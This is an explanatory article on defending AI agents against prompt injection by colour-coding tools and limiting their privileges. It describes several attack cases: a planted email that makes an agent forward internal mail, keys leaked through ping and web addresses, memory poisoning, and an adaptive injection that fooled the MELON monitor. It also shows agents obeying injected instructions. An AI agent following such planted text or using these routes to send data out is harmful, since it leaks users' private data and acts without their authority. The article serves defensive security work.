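# Defending AI agents against prompt injection by colour-coding tools and limiting their privileges

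## Why restrict an agent's tools instead of teaching the model to refuse?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. Tools are functions that let it do things like search the web, read a mailbox or send money. Strangers write much of the text these tools return, and they can put instructions in it. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model reads such instructions and follows them. The attack is indirect when the text arrives through a tool or a document instead of the user's message.

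Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions or add a detector that screens for them. Alternatively, they can assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Tim Kellogg's November 2025 proposal, which colours tools red or blue to keep untrusted content away from dangerous actions, takes this second approach, as does the much older practice of giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The case for restricting tools rests mostly on how model training and detectors have performed against determined attackers.

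### From a planted email to a tool call

Many agents get their tools from servers through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server sends the agent's software a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. The software adds that list to the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as more text.

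Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release) describes a typical attack. An attacker sends an email containing hidden text that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user later asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent calls its mail-reading tool, which adds the attacker's message to the model's input along with all the others. If the attack works, the model's next output is a call to the mail-sending tool with the attacker's address in it. The mail server receives what looks like an ordinary request from the user's own software under the user's own login. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

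Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, distinguish an agent misled by prompt injection from a chatbot that writes something harmful. The chatbot's failure is in its content, while the agent's is one of authorisation, because it took an action that nobody with the right to permit it had permitted. This suggests checking the agent's actions, whatever else is done about the text.

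### Why the model cannot separate data from instructions

SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases, resembles prompt injection. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into SQL, the language used to write such commands. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can change what the command does, and sometimes read or alter the entire database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which contain a placeholder where the input will go. The database works out the command's structure before filling the placeholder, so it treats the input as a value and not as part of the command.

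Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model has no step that determines which text is the command. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, including both the user's request and the attacker's email. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no equivalent. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one. David C does not call the problem insoluble, but thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever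 fix it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

Even if a model could perfectly separate the user's instructions from other text, users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as the items on a to-do list in a document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, notes that MCP's tool descriptions and the add-on skills that users install for agents also rely on the model following text it did not get from the user. A model that ignored all such text would resist injection but would be of little use for this kind of work. The model therefore has to judge whether the user would approve of each instruction it finds, and an attacker can write the text it uses to decide.

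### What the tests measure

Many of the published figures on agent defences come from AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The agent gets tools, data such as a mailbox or a list of transactions, and a legitimate request from a simulated user. The suite also plants injections in the data the agent will read, each meant to make the agent do something the user didn't request, such as inviting an outsider into a company's chat.

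Attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Either measure alone can mislead, since an agent that refuses to call any tool has an attack success rate of zero and almost no utility. Researchers measure utility both with and without injections, and a defence can do well in one condition and badly in the other.

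The number of tries the attacker gets also matters. An attacker with a hundred tries at one target needs only one to work, so some evaluators report the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. AgentDojo's own injections are static, meaning the suite's designers wrote them without knowledge of the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge, and the difference between the two has turned out to be very large.

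### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

The main evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack they thought most likely to break each one.

Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores each by how the target responds, selects the best, and updates the process that generates the next batch. The gradient version, which the team found unreliable, uses the target model's internal workings to adjust the text token by token. In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model suggests injections and learns from the scores. The search version keeps a population of injections and has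 a language model mutate the promising ones. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, tuned automatically | 96% to 98% |
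| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on sample attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on sample attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
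| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The rows are not a ranking, because the team kept each defence's original benchmark where it could. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different attack, the jailbreak, in which the user tries to misuse the model. The important comparison is between static and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's static injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same suite.

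Teaching the model to refuse is unreliable because injections can look like legitimate instructions. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented inviting an outsider to the company's chat as a validation step required before the user's request. Repeating the user's request does nothing to stop an injection that is framed as part of carrying it out. Another, which passed the Protect AI detector, read like an ordinary office memo: under a new policy, anyone who moves a calendar entry must log the change by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to flag this memo would also flag much of the honest workplace mail that reads like it, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

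An attacking program beat the MELON defence by adapting to it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it must have come from the tool results, so MELON flags an injection. Once the attacking program had a description of this scheme, it soon added a note to the injection telling any system that was summarising to disregard the instructions above. The harmful call then appeared only in the real run, so MELON did not flag it.

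On a subset of scenarios where the team compared automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, as a group, succeeded 100% of the time.

The tests favoured the attacker. The search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try, and the team set no practical limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Someone who sends one email to a stranger's agent has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks and are worth having as one layer of defence. None of the twelve defences restricted what an agent's tools can do, and there are still few adaptive tests of defences that do.

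### Injection rates in 2026

Models have improved a good deal since that study. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of its rivals, but strong attacks still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had independently succeeded with probability *p* = 4.7%, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would have been 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried.

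By September 2026 the corresponding rates were far lower. On a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

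But this benchmark is static. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions against other models, and scores depend on which attacks are included. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts, on an earlier version of the test. The September figure of 4.8% followed the addition of nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

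Anthropic cites the twelve-defence study as a reason to distrust fixed sets of attacks, and it also publishes adaptive tests. For coding tasks it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 90.93% of this version's attempts succeeded, and it got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, and it got through in 38 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The share of successful attempts fell to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1, but the attacker still got through at least once in 40 and 36 scenarios respectively, and this count matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

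In the Fable 5.1 test, a separate classifier for cybersecurity content diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Users' requests are diverted in the same way, so the overall result describes the product fairly but is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself. With Opus 5, some attacks succeeded against the model itself. Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, while a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each try.

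Results elsewhere look much better. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. In a browser, with both the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. The Decoder's headline about browser injection was based on a similar result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But red-teamers had developed the attacks in the September browser test against the older Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to the models being tested.

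An attack success rate of zero can also be short-lived. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, about one attempt in six succeeded, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, after both the models and the attackers had changed, coding was the weakest setting and the graphical interface was among the strongest.

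Almost all of this evidence comes from one company. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts; OpenAI published a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, a model it built for the purpose, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. Because GPT-Red supplied the training examples, this is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks that reached GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content, the route that matters for agents, succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat.

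Training makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do. At Fable 5.1's 0.1% success rate per attempt, a malicious email that reaches a thousand agents would succeed about once on average. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a misfiled message, but it is hard to accept if the outcome is a bank transfer. Willison (2026), the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, agrees that training has made injection much harder. He would still not deploy an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more skilled attacker would fail.

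### Four older ideas

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the same way, as an untrusted component, with the surrounding system enforcing the rules. Four ideas from computer security since the 1970s recur throughout the work on agents.

**Least privilege** is the principle, set out by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once broke this principle in a small way. It needed human approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but it could run `ping`, which contacts a server by name, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them in the name of the server it pinged. Looking up that name was enough to send the keys to the attacker.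 Few coding tasks require an agent to ping arbitrary addresses, and removing that permission would have closed this route even if the model followed the injected instruction.

A **confused deputy** is a program with authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. The agent in the planted-email attack is one, because it can open the user's mailbox and the attacker cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model. David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes somebody's text drops to that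 person's privileges. A random correspondent has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent reading that correspondent's email should not be able to do so either.

The model is a poor choice for enforcing such a rule. A **reference monitor**, an idea from Anderson's 1972 work, is a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it runs. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise the requirements, the monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. For a banking agent, the monitor could sit in front of the payment tool and reject any transfer to an account that the user has not already approved. An injection might make the model treat a transfer as urgent, but this would not affect the check, because the monitor only compares the account number with a list. The monitor can still fail if the list is wrong or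 if the agent has some other way to move money.

**Biba's integrity rules**, from 1977, supply a policy for the monitor to enforce. They give every program and every piece of data a level of trustworthiness. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the web address of an invisible image. Under Biba's rules, the app would have dropped to the document's level on reading it, and could not then have written to memory that was trusted in later conversations. Kellogg's red and blue tools express much the same restriction in a simpler form. Applied strictly, the restriction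 would severely limit an agent that handles email. The agent reads a stranger's text within moments of starting work, and from then on it could take no important action without approval from a trusted party, such as the user.

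## How does colour-coding tools work?

Tim Kellogg published the colour scheme on 3 November 2025 in *MCP Colors*, a blog post for people who build agents. He doesn't expect anyone to detect prompt injections reliably, so he classifies tools by what they do. He colours a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered. He colours it blue if it performs a critical action. Tools that do neither get no colour. An agent can have red tools or blue tools, but not both.

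Kellogg's red examples are a Google search tool, a tool that searches a database of medical codes acquired from the internet, and a PDF from a prospective customer that arrives with the user's first message. He colours data inputs like the PDF as well as tools, because an attachment can carry an injection before the agent has called any tools. His blue examples are deleting an email, changing a user's permissions and sending an email to the CEO.

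The email to the CEO shows why the term "critical action" is useful. Earlier accounts of the problem focused on tools that send private data out, and later on tools that change state, meaning that they alter stored data or settings. An email to the CEO does neither in any serious sense, since the CEO is entitled to see the information, but the wrong email, or a flood of them, could be very embarrassing. Willison (2025), summarising the scheme a day later, defined a critical action as something its owner would not want an attacker to be able to trigger, which covers both bank transfers and embarrassing emails. The label therefore depends partly on what the owner cares about, so two companies could reasonably give the same tool different colours.

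### From three conditions to two

The scheme simplifies an earlier one. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. One of his examples is an attack on agents that used GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker files an issue (a bug report) on a public project. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions in it, looks up the user's private code, and puts what it finds in a pull request (a proposed code change) that the attacker can read. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

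Browser developers had used a similar rule for years. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison (2025) dates to 2019, allows browser code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and an unsafe programming language such as C++, in which a small bug can let an attacker corrupt memory.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, took its name from Chromium's rule and its content largely from the trifecta. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

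- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The important addition to the trifecta is "change state", because an injection that deletes a company's files does serious harm without stealing anything.

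Meta's example is Email-Bot, an inbox assistant that an attacker could target by sending it an email containing malicious instructions. The developer could remove A (untrusted input) by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B (access to sensitive data or systems) by running it in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it. To remove C (changing data or communicating externally), the developer could let the bot write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

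Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, for instance in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" anyway. Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means a developer can't judge C without also judging B, because how much a change matters depends on the system it affects. With Kellogg's "critical action", the developer makes both judgements at once.

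The trifecta forbids an agent from combining untrusted content, private data and external communication. Kellogg assumes that private data is always present, as it is in his own work, so he only needs to forbid combining the other two. He then widens external communication to include all critical actions. LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You… about Software Security* (2024) makes the same reduction for browsers, where the code is already in C++, so the remaining choice is to keep untrustworthy inputs away from high privilege.

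Kellogg's assumption that private data is always present can make the colour rule too strict. Meta describes a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logins or private files, and can send requests to any site. It has A and C but not B, so Meta's rule permits it. Under Kellogg's assumption, the requests would be blue and the pages they return would be red, so the colour rule would forbid the assistant. Its developer could argue that a web request isn't critical when there is nothing to leak, but then a tool's colour would depend on the agent using it, and somebody would have to judge the tool again for each agent.

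The assumption can't make the rule too lax, as long as every tool that can send data out is blue. Any agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions would then have a blue tool and a red tool or input, so the colour rule would forbid it too.

OpenAI uses a similar pair of categories for ChatGPT. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

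### An example with six tools

Suppose an office assistant could have the following tools. The inbox, calendar and database tools only read.

| Tool | Colour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Red | Anyone can publish a page that appears in the results |
| Inbox | Red | Anyone can send the user an email |
| Calendar | Red | Outsiders can send invitations containing any text they like |
| Internal database | Neither | Only employees can write to it |
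| Send email | Blue | An attacker could use it to leak data or impersonate the user |
| Change permissions | Blue | An attacker could use it to open private files to an outsider |

The calendar is red because many calendars show an invitation before the user has accepted it, so a title and description written by an outsider can reach the model. This is easy to miss because the calendar seems like the user's own data. The database has no colour only because outsiders can't write to it. It would be red if it stored messages from a public contact form.

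The rule allows an agent to have any combination of web search, inbox, calendar and database, or any combination of database, send email and change permissions. The six tools form 2⁶ = 64 sets, including the empty set. The first group has 16 subsets and the second has 8. Two subsets, the empty set and the database alone, belong to both groups, so the rule allows 16 + 8 − 2 = 22 sets and forbids the other 42.

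If a developer left the calendar uncoloured, the rule would allow six more sets of tools, including one with the calendar, the database and send email. An outsider could then send an invitation and use its description to tell the agent to email the customer list to a certain address, and the rule would not prevent this.

Applied to the same tools, the three conditions of Willison's trifecta would forbid 26 of the 64 sets, all of which the colour rule also forbids. This count treats the inbox, calendar and database as holding private data, and send email as the only tool that plainly communicates externally. Of the other 16 sets that the colour rule forbids, 15 combine change permissions with a red tool. In these, an injection could give an outsider access to private files, or lock the user out of them, without the agent sending any message. The last set contains only web search and send email.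 It has no tool for reading private data, and the colour rule forbids it only because of Kellogg's assumption. That assumption is sensible here, since the user's own request may contain something private, and an attacker could also use the account to send phishing messages to the user's contacts.

### Separate agents, or one rule for the session

Kellogg leaves open whether a developer applies the rule before the agent starts or while it runs. In the first case, the developer permanently splits the tools between two agents. One gets the four reading tools and the other gets the database and the two blue tools, so neither ever has both colours. Anyone can check this by looking at the two lists. The separation fails if the reading agent passes its notes to the acting agent, because the notes may contain the attacker's instructions. The notes would then count as a red input, which is equivalent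 to a red tool under Kellogg's rule.

The second option gives a single agent all six tools and applies the rule to each session. The software around the model records whether the session is tainted, meaning that untrusted content may have influenced it. A session starts clean unless the user's first message includes untrusted content, such as the prospect's PDF. The first call to a red tool taints the session, and from then on the software blocks every call to a blue tool.

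Suppose the user asks the agent to give a colleague access to a folder, look up the sales figures, check tomorrow's meetings, look up the matching budget, and email everything to the finance team.

| Step | Call | Colour | Session before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change permissions | Blue | Clean | Runs |
| 2 | Query database for sales figures | Neither | Clean | Runs |
| 3 | Read calendar | Red | Clean | Runs, and taints the session |
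| 4 | Query database for the budget | Neither | Tainted | Runs |
| 5 | Send email | Blue | Tainted | Blocked |

Step 1 is safe because no attacker's text had reached the model when it made the call. Step 4 can still run because reading private data does no harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. The agent read some of the private data before the calendar and some after, but the order doesn't matter because all of it is in the model's input by step 5 and an attacker could use an injection to request any of it.

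The software blocks the email in step 5 even though the user requested it and the calendar was probably harmless. The rule applies whether or not an attack has happened. If the agent had sent the figures before opening the calendar, the email would have gone out. A session rule therefore permits everything that the fixed separation does, as well as any job that can finish its blue actions before its first red read. An agent can't reply to an email this way, because it has to read the email first. A person can approve the reply, or a check can endorse the content as safe for a stated purpose, which Kellogg calls de-coloring. Otherwise the agent needs a fresh session without the tainted text.

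The fixed separation needs only a correct list of tools. The session rule allows more freedom, but it also needs software that detects every red input and that the model can't bypass.

Keeping the three conditions separate allows one more kind of session. Meta describes an agent that starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to internal systems, and then makes a one-way switch, gaining that access and losing its ability to communicate. Before the switch, it can keep sending requests even after reading hostile pages, because it has no private data to leak. Kellogg's rule, which is based on the assumption that private data is always present, would block those requests after the first hostile page. The switch has to be one-way because private data stays in the model's input once the agent has read it.

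### Two hundred judgements

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which functions run and in what order. An agent chooses as it goes, so a security review has to consider every possible combination of its tools (Invariant Labs, 2025). Kellogg had about 200 tools, which form 2²⁰⁰ sets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. There are 200⁵, or 320 billion, sequences of just five calls, and testing them all at one per second would take about ten thousand years.

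Labelling takes 200 judgements, one per tool. A program can then check any set of tools by looking for at least one red and one blue. Adding a tool requires only one more judgement, even though it doubles the number of possible sets. Kellogg also values how the labels simplify discussion, because people can discuss whether a particular tool is really red instead of trying to imagine everything an agent might do.

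Labelling tools doesn't take long. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) classified 12,230 MCP tools from 1,360 servers. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them. Checking took about 21 seconds per tool on average, ranging from 10 seconds for a tool like a file reader to a minute for a search tool that draws on many sources. At that rate, checking 200 tools would take 70 minutes. It is harder to establish whether the labels are right, and Kellogg also used a language model to assign his labels.

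Zhao and colleagues also showed that tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. They built ten chains of real tools, each with one that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. They planted an injection in the text the first tool would bring in, turned off human approval in the coding program Cursor, and ran each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email leaked data in eight of its ten runs. When the team tried this chain with other models, the attack always failed against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and usually succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

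Kellogg's rule would have forbidden all ten chains based on the labels alone, whichever model was running, including the one chain that never leaked. That chain's tools scraped web pages, read work plans and created folders in a music collection, and Zhao and colleagues think they were too unrelated for the model to connect them. The labels don't indicate how plausible an attack is, so the rule will inevitably forbid some harmless combinations.

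Checking colours instead of combinations works only if each danger can be traced to a particular red tool and a particular blue one. If the database tool in the example could also write, an agent could read a hostile web page and save a summary to the database without breaking the rule. The next day, another agent that can read the database and send email could read the summary as trusted data. To prevent this, the developer would have to colour the writing tool blue, or treat the database as red from then on.

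### Tools that are both colours

Some tools bring in untrusted content and perform a critical action in the same call. Under a fixed separation, no agent can have such a tool, because the tool breaks the rule by itself. Under the session rule, an agent could use it once in a clean session. The result would then taint the session, and the software would block a second call.

The developer can often split a tool, so that an email tool that reads and sends becomes a red tool that reads and a blue tool that sends. GitHub's MCP server, which Willison describes as mixing all three parts of the trifecta, would become a red tool for reading public issues, an uncoloured tool for reading private code and a blue tool for creating pull requests.

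Web fetch, which downloads the page at a given address, is harder to split. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the address itself can carry data to the attacker's site, which is how the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app worked. The agent has to send the request to get the page, so a developer can't put sending and receiving in separate tools.

The remaining option is to restrict which addresses the tool accepts. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites is not enough, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, and because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. ChatGPT instead checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain this user's secrets and the agent can load it. Otherwise, the agent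 tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says the page itself may still contain harmful instructions, so in Kellogg's terms the check removes most of the blue from web fetch but none of the red.

The tool is still partly blue because an attacker can use addresses that are already public. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to find them, and then use an injection to have the agent spell out a secret by visiting those pages in order. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, but notes that a limited leak would still be possible. An attacker could get around that limit by publishing a separate page for each letter in each position, or 260 pages for a ten-letter secret.

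Anthropic limits its web fetch tool to addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned, so Claude can't build an address with a secret in it. It still warns developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design. Claude's ordinary chat product was vulnerable because it remembers past conversations, which gives an attacker private data to steal.

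How common such tools are depends on whether web fetch counts as one. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text and 190 that can send data out, but only 6 that do both. They class fetching tools only as bringing text in. The figure would be higher on OpenAI's account of the risk, which also counts the requested address as a way to send data out. The figure also excludes tools that the team couldn't get to work and blue actions that send nothing, such as deleting files. One of the six, `execute-command`, runs any command the agent gives it. An attacker could use it to download instructions, read a file of secret keys and upload the keys, and restricting the addresses that a separate fetch tool accepts would not prevent this.

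### Levels from 1 to 5

A colleague of Kellogg's suggested grading each of the two colours from 1 to 5 and letting users set thresholds. A document from a known supplier might be red 2 and a random web page red 5. Kellogg likes this because it allows for partial trust and separates the labels, which describe the tools, from the thresholds, which describe how much risk a user will accept. He gives no rule for combining levels when an agent reads from several sources, and the choice of rule can determine whether the agent exceeds a threshold.

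Suppose the calendar is red 2, the inbox red 3 and web search red 4, and the user lets the agent send email as long as the session's red level is 4 or lower. The software could set the session's level to the highest level among the tools the agent has read from, or to the sum of their levels.

| What the agent has read | Maximum | Send email? | Sum | Send email? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
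| Calendar and inbox | 3 | Yes | 5 | No |
| Calendar, three times | 2 | Yes | 6 | No |

If the levels of all tool calls are added together, three calendar reads count as worse than one search of the open web. If only the highest level counts, an agent could read ten thousand calendar entries from strangers and still be at level 2.

Whether it is better to add the levels or take the maximum depends on what the levels measure. If a level were the percentage chance that a source contains an injection, then reading a level 2 and a level 3 source would give a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%, assuming the two are independent, which is very close to the sum of 5%. Fifty emails with a 1% chance each would give about 40%, while the maximum would still be 1%. But reading an unchanged calendar three times adds no risk after the first reading, so the sum would be too high. If each level instead meant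 ten times the risk of the one below, a level 2 source at 0.1% and a level 3 source at 1% would together come to about 1.1%, and the maximum would be nearly right. If the levels only rank the sources from better to worse, adding them has no clear meaning.

Designers of other systems have also had to choose between taking the maximum and adding up. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a critical call gets the trust level of the least trusted input that contributed to it, however many harmless steps lie between them. This maximum rule suits threats in which one hostile message is enough to cause harm. Adding up makes more sense for measuring how much influence an attacker has. *Trident* (2026) notes that an earlier system, FIDES, labels a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data as carrying one bit, but keeps no budget across answers. Twenty such answers could together select any one of about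 a million outcomes, even though each is labelled as one bit.

Blue levels raise the same problem. Kellogg worried about the CEO getting too many emails as well as the wrong one. If each email is blue 2, the maximum is 2 after one email and still 2 after a thousand, so only a running total would detect that there were too many. Red and blue levels also have to combine with each other. An agent with red 5 and blue 1 and an agent with red 3 and blue 3 both add up to 6, but their highest levels are 5 and 3, so a limit of 4 on the highest level would stop the first agent but not the second. Plain colours avoid these problems because, if every red read counts as 1 and the limit is 0, the maximum and the sum always give the same result.

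## Who assigns the labels, and can they be trusted?

Kellogg's rule checks colours, so it is only as reliable as whoever assigned them. A tool's author knows best what the tool does, and MCP already has fields, called annotations, where authors can describe it. But authors may leave these fields blank, fill them in wrongly or lie. The company that deploys the agent can assign its own labels instead, by hand or with a language model, though it usually knows less about the tool.

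### MCP's four hints

MCP gained annotations in March 2025. A tool's definition can contain a display title and four true-or-false fields, which *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains on the protocol's official blog. All four fields are optional, and each has a default.

| Hint | True if | Default | Nearest colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify anything | False | Blue if false |
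| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True | Blue if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Neither |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Red, blue or both |

Under MCP's worst-case defaults, a client (the software that connects the model to MCP servers) would have to treat a tool with no annotations as both red and blue, because the tool might bring in a stranger's text or delete files. Most servers have no annotations, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), so a client that applied the defaults literally would block much of what people use MCP for. Many clients don't apply them literally. Even MCP's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when its developers accepted a change by Hungerford (posting as olaservo,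 2026) in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

Hints are more useful when they are filled in. Suppose a client colours a tool red if it is read-only and open-world, and blue if it isn't read-only. The office assistant's web search, inbox and calendar would be red, its internal database would have no colour, and its tools for sending email and changing permissions would be blue. All six results would be correct, as long as the calendar's author remembered that outsiders can send invitations and marked the tool as open-world.

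The same method fails for web fetch. Web fetch is read-only and open-world, so the method would colour it red, but an attacker can also send data out in the requested address. Dumbris objects that `openWorldHint` mixes two risks, reading untrusted input and sending data out. If a client assumed both risks whenever the hint was true, it would colour web search blue as well as red, and no agent could have it under the fixed separation. The meaning of "open world" also varies. Hungerford and colleagues note that "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs.

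`destructiveHint` is a poor guide to whether a tool is blue. Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest author could set the hint to false, but Kellogg gives an unwanted email to the CEO as an example of a critical action.

None of the hints marks private data. Kellogg's rule doesn't need such a hint, but a client would need one to apply Willison's trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two. Without it, the client couldn't determine that Meta's research assistant has no private data to leak.

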